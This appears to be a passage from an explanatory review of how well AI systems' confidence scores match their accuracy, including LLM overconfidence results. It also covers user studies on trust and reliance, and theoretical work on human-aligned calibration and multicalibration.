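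Some of that fall may reflect higher accuracy. A model that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90 points if it is right 5% of the time and 50 points if it is right 45% of the time, but it is no better at recognising its mistakes in the second case.

Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The one human volunteer scored 0.105. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

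In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models answered 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of synthetic financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. The scores were so similar that they were also little help in choosing which answers to check. Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because a date or company name was in an unexpected form, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy may be smaller.

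The gap was much larger on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempt them. Its forecasts across the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 50% every time.

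The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The AUC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The selection method also favoured overconfidence, because a problem was more likely to make the list if the model had overestimated its chances of solving it. And the model was forecasting whether it would find a proof, which is a different task from rating a finished answer.

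### The effect of post-training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training often damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence. In the usual chat format, post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 73% but also raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22. The chat format accounted for only a small part of the increase in ECE.

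Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the difference in training objectives. Base models learn by minimising log loss, which penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them are right. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, its average loss at a stated probability *q* is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.696 at 70% and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the true rate, provided the model can learn to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

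Much post-training rewards preferred or correct answers without penalizing excess confidence. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between answers was much worse. Benchmarks may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains.

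Post-training can also improve calibration if developers aim for it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence more accurately cut its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and studies disagree on whether this improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 and 0.042 for a reasoning model built from it, with almost the same accuracy. The benefit seemed to come from considering alternatives and backtracking, since calibration worsened when the researchers removed those steps.

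Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice!*, found the same with questions about how confident experts are in statements on climate and health. In their tests, accuracy was 89.3% when the model could search for evidence and 48.7% when it could only reason. On questions from a prediction market, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports the worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.395, for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, and the best, 0.120, for Claude Opus 4.5.

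Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, while Mei and Lacombe and their colleagues varied how much a model reasoned. Some reasoning may help a model notice a weak answer, but more may only add arguments for an answer it has already chosen, especially when it lacks the facts. The *ConfidenceBench* results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, with Brier scores of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

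Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident depends partly on how its uncertainty is estimated. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers from base models that worked through school maths problems step by step. The most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Agreement between samples therefore understated the models' accuracy, whereas most studies that ask models to state their confidence as a percentage find overconfidence.

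### When inputs differ from the tuning data

A model's scores are calibrated for a particular set of cases, so they can become miscalibrated when the cases change, even if the model stays the same. When the physician's software gave a score of 73%, it was right for 75% of patients in the familiar group and 55% in the unfamiliar one. At a clinic where the two groups are equal in size, it would be right on only 65% of the scans it scored at 73%. Refitting the temperature there could lower the score to 65%, but that would be 10 points too low for the familiar group and 10 points too high for the unfamiliar one.

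A new scanner or an unfamiliar disease can cause worse errors, because softmax divides 100% of the probability among the classes the network already has. A classifier for eye diseases will label a chest X-ray as an eye disease, possibly with high confidence. Wang and colleagues tested ways to detect such inputs by giving image models images from other sources, images of classes absent from training, and images of chests. Their own method reconstructs each input from the network's internal features and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. They report that it detected unfamiliar inputs 11% to 97% better than ensembles did.

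Language models face changes of this kind all the time, because users can ask about anything. Ulmer and colleagues found that the way five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, with calibration errors of up to 44%. In the Sánchez study, the researcher kept the questions the same but added irrelevant documents to the folder. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, yet it still gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Among Fable 5's answers at that confidence level, average confidence fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.9%.

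Hospitals can check a model's confidence scores against their own labelled cases before relying on them. Conformal prediction, which turns scores into prediction sets, also needs labelled cases that are representative of those it will be used on. A small sample will reveal only large errors in the scores. If a model gives 100 local scans a score of 73% and is right about 73 of them, the margin of error is still about nine percentage points either way.

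## What users do with a confidence score

Even a score that matches a hospital's own results is useful only if it improves people's decisions. Researchers at first expected that people would follow the AI when its confidence was high and use their own judgement when it was low, and that together they would make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Many early experiments, such as Lai and Tan's on fake hotel reviews, couldn't test this properly because the AI was so much better than the participants that anything that made people follow it more often would improve their results.

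### The first tests

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) chose a task on which people and the AI were closer in ability. Their 72 participants read short census profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was right on 75% of the cases, and participants were right on 65% without its help. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 more predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and the model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

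The scores did help participants adjust their trust from case to case. Participants who saw no scores switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw scores switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, but the scores made little difference below that. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer.

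But participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate. The profiles that were difficult for the model were also difficult for participants, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. They therefore had no better answer of their own when the model's confidence was low. They usually agreed already with its high-confidence predictions, so the extra switching affected few cases. Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that the model ignored marital status, the most informative item in the profile, but this didn't change how often they switched. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

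In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the score with a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. Participants then switched about equally often at every confidence level, as if they had seen only the prediction. Only nine people took part in this experiment. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on a much larger scale, with 1,626 crowd workers recruited and about 100 people in each condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school admission questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

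On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's advice and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. However, no group saw the advice without the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score contributed.

Adding explanations brought no significant improvement. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. For book reviews, however, explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to them.

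Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. This gave people a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but they still had to work out which answer was right. They agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not significantly improve either.

### Scores that run too high or too low

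In both studies, the researchers had checked or corrected the calibration of their main models' scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when scores don't match the AI's accuracy. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

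In the first experiment, 126 participants saw ten photographs without learning the correct answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, when random guessing would give 33%. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But the AI's confidence scores affected what people did on the next 30 photographs.

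A second experiment, with another 126 people, used the same three versions of the AI. This time the researchers told participants in advance whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also gave the correct answer after each of the first ten photographs, and then the AI's overall accuracy. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly.

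| Average score shown (the AI was right 70% of the time) | Switched to the AI's answer, not told | Switched to the AI's answer, told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of its advice, and telling them about the error recovered almost none of it. Once they knew, people with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice. Their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before, apparently because they took the faulty scores to mean that the predictions were faulty too.

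The notice's wording may have made this worse. The researchers illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice the real one, so participants who took it as a guide would have corrected too much. A notice with the actual figures might have worked better.

### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to correct for overconfident or underconfident scores if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judged from its confidence score whether it was right. They were then told immediately whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with ordinary scores, from 55% to 87% with overconfident ones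 and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones.

The researchers modelled each person's belief *v* that the AI was right as a function of its score *c*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes every score exactly as stated. On average, participants started with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69, so they treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right, and a score of 90% as an 89% chance. In the model, each outcome changes both numbers in proportion to how surprising it was. If the AI is wrong after giving a score of 90%, the person trusts it less in general and gives its scores less weight.

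Some participants used an AI with reversed scores, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned to use the scores. Most people could therefore learn that scores were too high or too low, but many could not drop the idea that more confidence means more accuracy.

The conditions were much better for learning than in most workplaces. The scores differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. The physician with the breast scans gets a prompt biopsy result only for the patients she sends for one. If the software wrongly calls a lump benign and she sends the patient home, she may not learn of the mistake for years.

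Users may rely more on the accuracy they have seen from an AI than on its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found stated confidence influenced whether people believed an answer was correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

### Calibrated scores and how people perceive them

Li and colleagues scripted their AI's answers and scores, whereas *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared real models that differed in calibration. One model predicted rain, and recalibration reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008. Participants saw a forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, they decided whether to approve loans. Recalibration alone did not make people's decisions follow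 the forecasts more closely, and trust ratings did not differ between versions.

The researchers suspected that people perceive probabilities as less extreme than they are, as prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk from behavioural economics, predicts. One standard formula for the perceived probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

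With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used for US participants, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. To compensate, the researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities before displaying them, so that a true 79% appeared as 90% or slightly more. Decisions then followed the forecasts significantly more closely than with any other version.

But following a forecast closely is different from deciding well. Someone planning a wedding may sensibly move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain, and the experiment did not measure whether people's choices suited their circumstances. The exaggerated scores would also mislead anyone who took them literally, including the physician when she multiplies a probability by the harm of a missed cancer.

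### Labels that match or contradict the answer

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was scripted to be right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

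Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe a label that matched the correctness of a single answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The labels were calibrated in this sense on eight puzzles, reversed on seven, and medium on five. By this definition, even a system that is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense would be miscalibrated on one in ten of its 90% answers. The experiment therefore compares helpful labels with misleading ones, which is closer to a test of discrimination than a comparison of two levels of ECE.

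The study also measured two kinds of error. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it:

$$\mathrm{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Odds}(\text{first right, AI wrong, final wrong})}{\mathrm{Odds}(\text{first right, AI wrong, final right})}$$

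$$\mathrm{CB} = \frac{\mathrm{Odds}(\text{first wrong, AI right, final wrong})}{\mathrm{Odds}(\text{first wrong, AI right, final right})}$$

Automation bias was 0.14 with matching labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. Read as simple odds, people gave up about one right answer for every seven they kept when the labels matched, and about one for every two when the labels were misleading. Conservatism bias was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with misleading ones, so people usually ignored right advice when it was labeled "low".

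Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label did not fit the advice. A simpler explanation is that participants followed advice labelled "high" and ignored advice labelled "low", which would produce the same pattern even if they noticed nothing about calibration. When the advice is wrong, a misleading label is always a high one, and automation bias was also exactly 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. The two sets of labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap between 20 points and 2.

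People don't always follow a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the more confident the AI was that someone was lying, the further participants' judgements were from the AI's. With the more accurate version of the AI, the average gap was 7.9 when it was undecided and 26.4 when it was very confident that someone was lying. With the less accurate version, the gap rose from 5.8 to 39.5. This is probably partly because an extreme judgement leaves more room to disagree. But the gaps were smaller when the AI was very confident that someone was telling the truth, so people seem to have been especially reluctant to accept an accusation.

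### Drift in users' confidence in themselves

Users also have to judge how likely they are to be right without the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each additional point of confidence in their first answer reduced the odds that people would adopt conflicting advice by about 42%. A display that changes users' confidence in themselves could therefore change whether they adopt the AI's advice, even if their opinion of the AI stays the same.

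Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found evidence that people's confidence in their own answers can shift toward an AI's. They asked 270 people to predict incomes from census profiles in three stages of 40 cases each: first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right on 80% of its cases and had an average confidence of 80.4%. People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's in the second stage and was still closer in the third than at the start. Their accuracy did not change significantly. The shift was weaker for participants who learned after every case whether they had been right, and by the third stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

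The effect of this drift depends on the person's initial confidence. Participants working alone were right on about 64% of cases, so someone who drifts from 70% confidence to 80% becomes more overconfident, while someone who drifts down from 95% becomes less overconfident. Either way, the person's confidence now partly reflects the AI's, which makes it less useful for deciding who should handle a case.

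It's less certain that the AI's scores caused the drift. Every group that worked with an AI saw its scores, and no group worked with an AI whose average confidence was, say, 60%. People's confidence may have changed partly because of practice, or because they had seen how often the AI agreed with them.

Several other studies measured people's confidence in their decisions after they had seen the AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. This could be reasonable, since more certain advice may be more likely to be right. The increase in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is harder to justify, because explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. In *Not All Uncertainty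 Is Equal*, by contrast, participants reported slightly lower self-confidence with one of the chatbot uncertainty displays than with no display.

### When a score helps

A score helps users choose between the AI's answer and an alternative, so its value depends on both. Suppose a user follows the AI when its score is at least *t* and answers alone when it is lower. Let *s(c)* be the share of cases with score *c*, *a(c)* the AI's accuracy on them and *h(c)* the user's own accuracy on the same cases. Compared with always following the AI, the user's accuracy changes by

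$$\Delta = \sum_{c<t} s(c)\,\bigl[h(c)-a(c)\bigr].$$

Users who copy the AI's high-scoring answers and handle the low-scoring cases themselves do better than if they always copied the AI only if they are, on average, more accurate than it on the low-scoring cases. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews with higher scores and 18 of the 25 with lower ones, so a user who always copied it would get 42 of the 50 right. If she answered the 25 low-scoring reviews herself, she would need to get at least 19 of them right to do better.

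| AI's right answers (higher scores, lower scores) | User's own accuracy on the lower-scoring reviews | Expected right answers out of 50 | Compared with always copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 18 | 82% | 44.5 | +2.5 |
| 24 and 18 | 60% | 39 | −3 |
| 21 and 21 | 82% | 41.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, she is as accurate on these reviews as unaided participants were on beer reviews overall, and the score helps her. In the second, the score identifies the AI's weaker answers equally well, but her own answers are less accurate. In the third, the AI is just as accurate overall, but its score no longer separates good answers from bad ones, so she gains nothing by using it to choose. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were in a similar position to hers in the second row. They could use the scores to see when to doubt the AI, but they would have done no better by answering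 those cases themselves.

Instead of relying on her own opinion, the physician can order a biopsy or ask a colleague to read the scan, and either may be more reliable than both her and the software. But the score is useful only if it can change her decision. Given how she weighs the two errors, she should order a biopsy whenever the score for "benign" is below 90%, so more accurate scores between 60% and 80%, for example, would not help her patients. She needs the software to identify the scans on which "benign" is more than 90% likely to be right, and to be accurate about that probability.

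## Why a calibrated score can still mislead a rational user

A user usually has her own opinion of a case, and calibration does not ensure any particular relationship between that opinion and the system's score. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can make a rational user's decisions less accurate, even when every score is calibrated and she believes every score.

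Their model covers yes-or-no decisions. The user looks at the case and forms a confidence *H* that the answer is yes, which takes one of a few levels such as "low" or "high". The system also has a confidence *B* that the answer is yes. If the question is whether a lump is cancer, "benign, 73% confident" means *B* is 0.27. The user's policy π(*h*, *b*) is 1 if she says yes when *H* = *h* and *B* = *b*, and 0 if she says no.

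Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user never becomes less inclined to say yes when either confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. They call such a policy monotone:

$$h \le h' \ \text{and}\ b \le b' \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(h,b) \le \pi(h',b').$$

For example, suppose a doctor treats a patient when she and the system are both 70% confident that treatment will help. She would also treat the patient if both were 80% confident.

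### An example with four kinds of case

Suppose the physician is labelling old scans for a study, so mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The scans fall into four equally common kinds.

| Her confidence in cancer (*H*) | System's confidence in cancer (*B*) | True chance of cancer | Best answer | Best monotone answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | No | No |
| High | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
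| Low | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| High | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

The system is perfectly calibrated because the true chance of cancer averages (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4 when *B* is 0.4 and (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 when *B* is 0.6. Her own confidence is also informative, since the chance of cancer averages 0.45 when her confidence is low and 0.55 when it is high.

The best policy is right (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 75% of the time. But when her confidence is high, she has to say yes at a score of 0.4 and no at 0.6, which no monotone user would do. The best of the six monotone policies is to say yes unless both confidences are low, which is right 70% of the time. Following *B* alone is right 60% of the time, and following *H* alone is right 55% of the time.

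This could happen if she and the software tend to make the same mistake. Perhaps both confuse old surgical scars with tumours, so many of the scans that both flag are harmless. When only one of them flags a scan, it may be because she knows the patient's history or because the software has detected a faint pattern that she missed.

### The impossibility theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many decision problems like this one. In each, *B* is perfectly calibrated and the chance of yes never falls as *H* rises, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy π*:

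$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(T,Y)] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u(T,Y)] \quad \text{for every monotone } \pi.$$

Here *T* is the decision, *Y* is the true answer and *u* is the value of the result. The proof needs only two situations with the same *B*. In the first, which has the higher *H*, the true answer is too unlikely to be yes to justify acting, while in the second it is likely enough. A monotone user must say yes at least as often in the first situation, where she shouldn't, as in the second, where she should, so some other policy always does better than hers.

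A more accurate model would not necessarily help. The theorem holds even when *B* is the exact probability given all the information available to the system, because the user may have information the system lacks.

The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not how common they are. Whether a monotone user loses out also depends on how bad each mistake is. If the physician were deciding on biopsies for these patients, and a missed cancer were nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she would lose nothing by ordering one in all four cases, and that policy is monotone. In this example, a monotone user loses out only if the chance of cancer needed to justify saying yes lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

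"Rational" also has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Guo and colleagues. Their imaginary decision-maker knows the probability behind every combination of signals, so she would read the table and score 75%. The theorem applies to someone who has never seen the table and reasonably assumes that more confidence means a higher chance.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a related result without assuming monotone users. They showed that any fixed rule for combining several calibrated predictions into one yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worst predictor alone, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same predictor. In their two-predictor example, answering yes only when both confidences are high is correct just 45% of the time. The exception is that a calibrated predictor that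 is completely certain is always safe to follow. Otherwise, Peng and colleagues argue, people need to know how the predictions vary together, which they can't learn from each predictor's calibration.

### Human-aligned confidence

The remedy that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose is human-aligned confidence, meaning scores under which the true chance of yes never falls when the system's confidence or the user's own confidence rises:

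$$h \le h',\ b \le b' \;\Rightarrow\; P(Y{=}1 \mid h,b) \le P(Y{=}1 \mid h',b').$$

If this holds exactly, some monotone policy is the best possible. They also define an approximate version, α-alignment, which allows the true chance to fall by up to α after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of *H*. There is then always a monotone policy π that comes close to the best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] \le \alpha\Bigl[u(1,1)-u(0,1)+\tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(u(0,0)-u(1,0)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

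In *u*(1, 0), the first number is the decision and the second is the truth. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the bracket equals 2.5, so an α of 0.02 limits the loss to five percentage points. The bound can be very loose. The largest fall in the physician's table is 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4, and an α of 0.4 gives a bound of 100 percentage points, although her actual loss is five.

The user still has to find the good policy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a learner can find it when the truth is revealed after every case. With four levels of user confidence and ten possible scores, a learner that assumes nothing must learn 40 combinations separately. Under perfect alignment, it needs only four thresholds, one for each confidence level. Over *T* decisions, the total loss from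 learning can grow as fast as $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$ in general, where |*H*| is the number of confidence levels and |*B*| is the number of possible scores. With alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps the loss to the order of $\sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$, regardless of the number of scores.

These results are about algorithms, and people may learn differently. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also leave partial feedback, like the feedback the physician gets from biopsies, to future work.

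### Securing alignment by multicalibration

Engineers can achieve alignment by using multicalibration, a method from fairness research that calibrates a score within each of many groups at once. Here, each group contains the cases in which the user has the same level of confidence.

One procedure starts with past cases for which engineers know the user's confidence, the system's score and the true answer. They group the cases by the user's confidence, sort each group by score and divide it into bins of equal size. For a new case, the system finds the matching bin and displays the share of past cases in that bin for which the true answer was yes.

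After this correction, a score of *b* means a chance of *b* at every level of *H*, so a higher score never means a lower chance. With limited data, each score may be slightly wrong. If each error is at most α/2, two scores can be out of order by at most α. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez derive their guarantee this way.

In the physician's example, the corrected scores are the true chances in the table. When she is confident of cancer, a displayed 0.6 becomes 0.4, and a displayed 0.4 becomes 0.7. She can now reach 75% accuracy by saying yes whenever the score is above one half. She no longer has to weigh her own confidence against the score, because the score already includes it. Oddly, two physicians can see different scores for the same scan, both calibrated, because one is more confident of cancer than the other.

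### Four tasks and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in real data by reanalysing 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who had dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm or guessed incomes from census data with advice from an AI. They measured performance by AUC, this time comparing yes cases with no cases rather than right answers with wrong ones. People's final answers were better than their first ones on all four tasks, but beat the AI alone only on cities, where alignment was best. On the census task, where alignment was worst, the AUC was 77.3% for people alone, 79.9% for people with advice and 80.0% for the AI alone.

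This is weak evidence that alignment made the difference, because the tasks differed in many other ways. Misalignment also seems a poor explanation for why people did worse than the AI on the paintings. The largest fall in the true chance there was only 0.058, compared with 0.298 for census data, yet people with advice still scored 82.0%, below the AI's 86.7%. They may have given too much weight to their own answers. The researchers advised caution until someone had varied alignment within a single task.

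*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and stated how confident they were that a card drawn at random from the pile was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their answer.

The AI was calibrated by design, and the researchers controlled its alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people tended to see too many black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, and too many red cards when it had fewer. The largest fall in the true chance was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in two better-aligned groups.

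In the better-aligned groups, participants who began with the less likely colour switched at a rate at least 0.15 higher than in the less-aligned groups. Those who began with the more likely colour kept it at a rate 0.01 to 0.02 lower.

The theorem explains little of that gap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that the best monotone policy would be almost equally accurate in each group. The gap more likely arose because the biased cards pulled people towards the AI's figure, so that figure seldom contradicted their mistakes.

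A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because its cards were chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's but it received multicalibrated scores. The largest fall in the true chance was 0.12 instead of 0.20. Participants corrected bad guesses and kept good ones more often, but each rate rose by only 0.02, and the evidence that they corrected more bad guesses was weak.

### Monotone users, stated confidence and shared corrections

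People seem to be monotone on average. In the four tasks, the more confident the AI was of yes, the further its advice moved people's confidence towards yes, whatever they had thought at first. The card game showed the same pattern, but each participant played only 24 rounds, too few for the researchers to check whether individuals were consistent. Li and Steyvers' experiment with reversed scores suggests the assumption holds for many people but not all, because feedback taught some participants a policy that wasn't monotone.

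Multicalibration also requires the user to state her confidence before she sees the score. This takes time, and people are poor judges of their own confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who had no help calibrating their self-confidence considered it more appropriate than those who had help did, although theirs was the least appropriate. Prompting people to think and giving them feedback both made their self-confidence more appropriate, but prompting made the experience worse and feedback took longer.

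The method uses a physician's confidence only to sort cases into groups, so consistent overconfidence isn't a problem. Inconsistency is more serious, because she then uses the same word for different kinds of case on different days. Asking for her confidence before showing the score keeps that score from influencing her, but earlier scores may already have shifted her confidence, as in the income-prediction study by Li and colleagues. A correction fitted to her old habits could therefore become outdated as she uses the system.

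Software could instead predict her confidence. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) reports that simple models predicted people's self-confidence with 67% accuracy. That accuracy would not be enough in the physician's example. The software might put her in the right group two times in three, with its mistakes spread evenly. If it recalibrated the score on those guesses, someone who followed the new score would be right about 60% of the time, the same as with the original *B*.

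It is also unclear whether one correction can serve many users. The card-game researchers pooled data from the 260 calibration participants who remained after exclusions. Each played 24 games, giving an average of about 310 games for each of the 20 bins (five per confidence level), yet noticeable misalignment remained. A hospital would struggle to collect that much data for each physician. If it pools data across physicians, "high" may mean a slight suspicion for one and near-certainty for another, and the correction may suit neither. Nizri and colleagues also used one curve for everyone when they exaggerated probabilities, although they note that its parameter can vary with the task, the person and the culture.

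### Deliberately uncalibrated advice

Some researchers have given up calibration on purpose. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same four kinds of task, with advice made by averaging the answers of earlier participants. People changed their response after about half of the advice they saw. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether someone would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, using the formula

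$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(s|A|+m)}}.$$

Here *A* is the log-odds of the original confidence, *s* scales it and *m* sets a minimum strength. With *s* = 1 and *m* = 1, the system displays an original 60% as 80% and never displays less than 73% for its preferred answer. The fitted formula made the advice overconfident but never changed the recommended answer.

Vodrahalli and colleagues compared the original and exaggerated advice with 50 new US participants per task, randomly assigning each person to one version. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only the paintings and cities tasks, where exaggeration raised their accuracy by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively.

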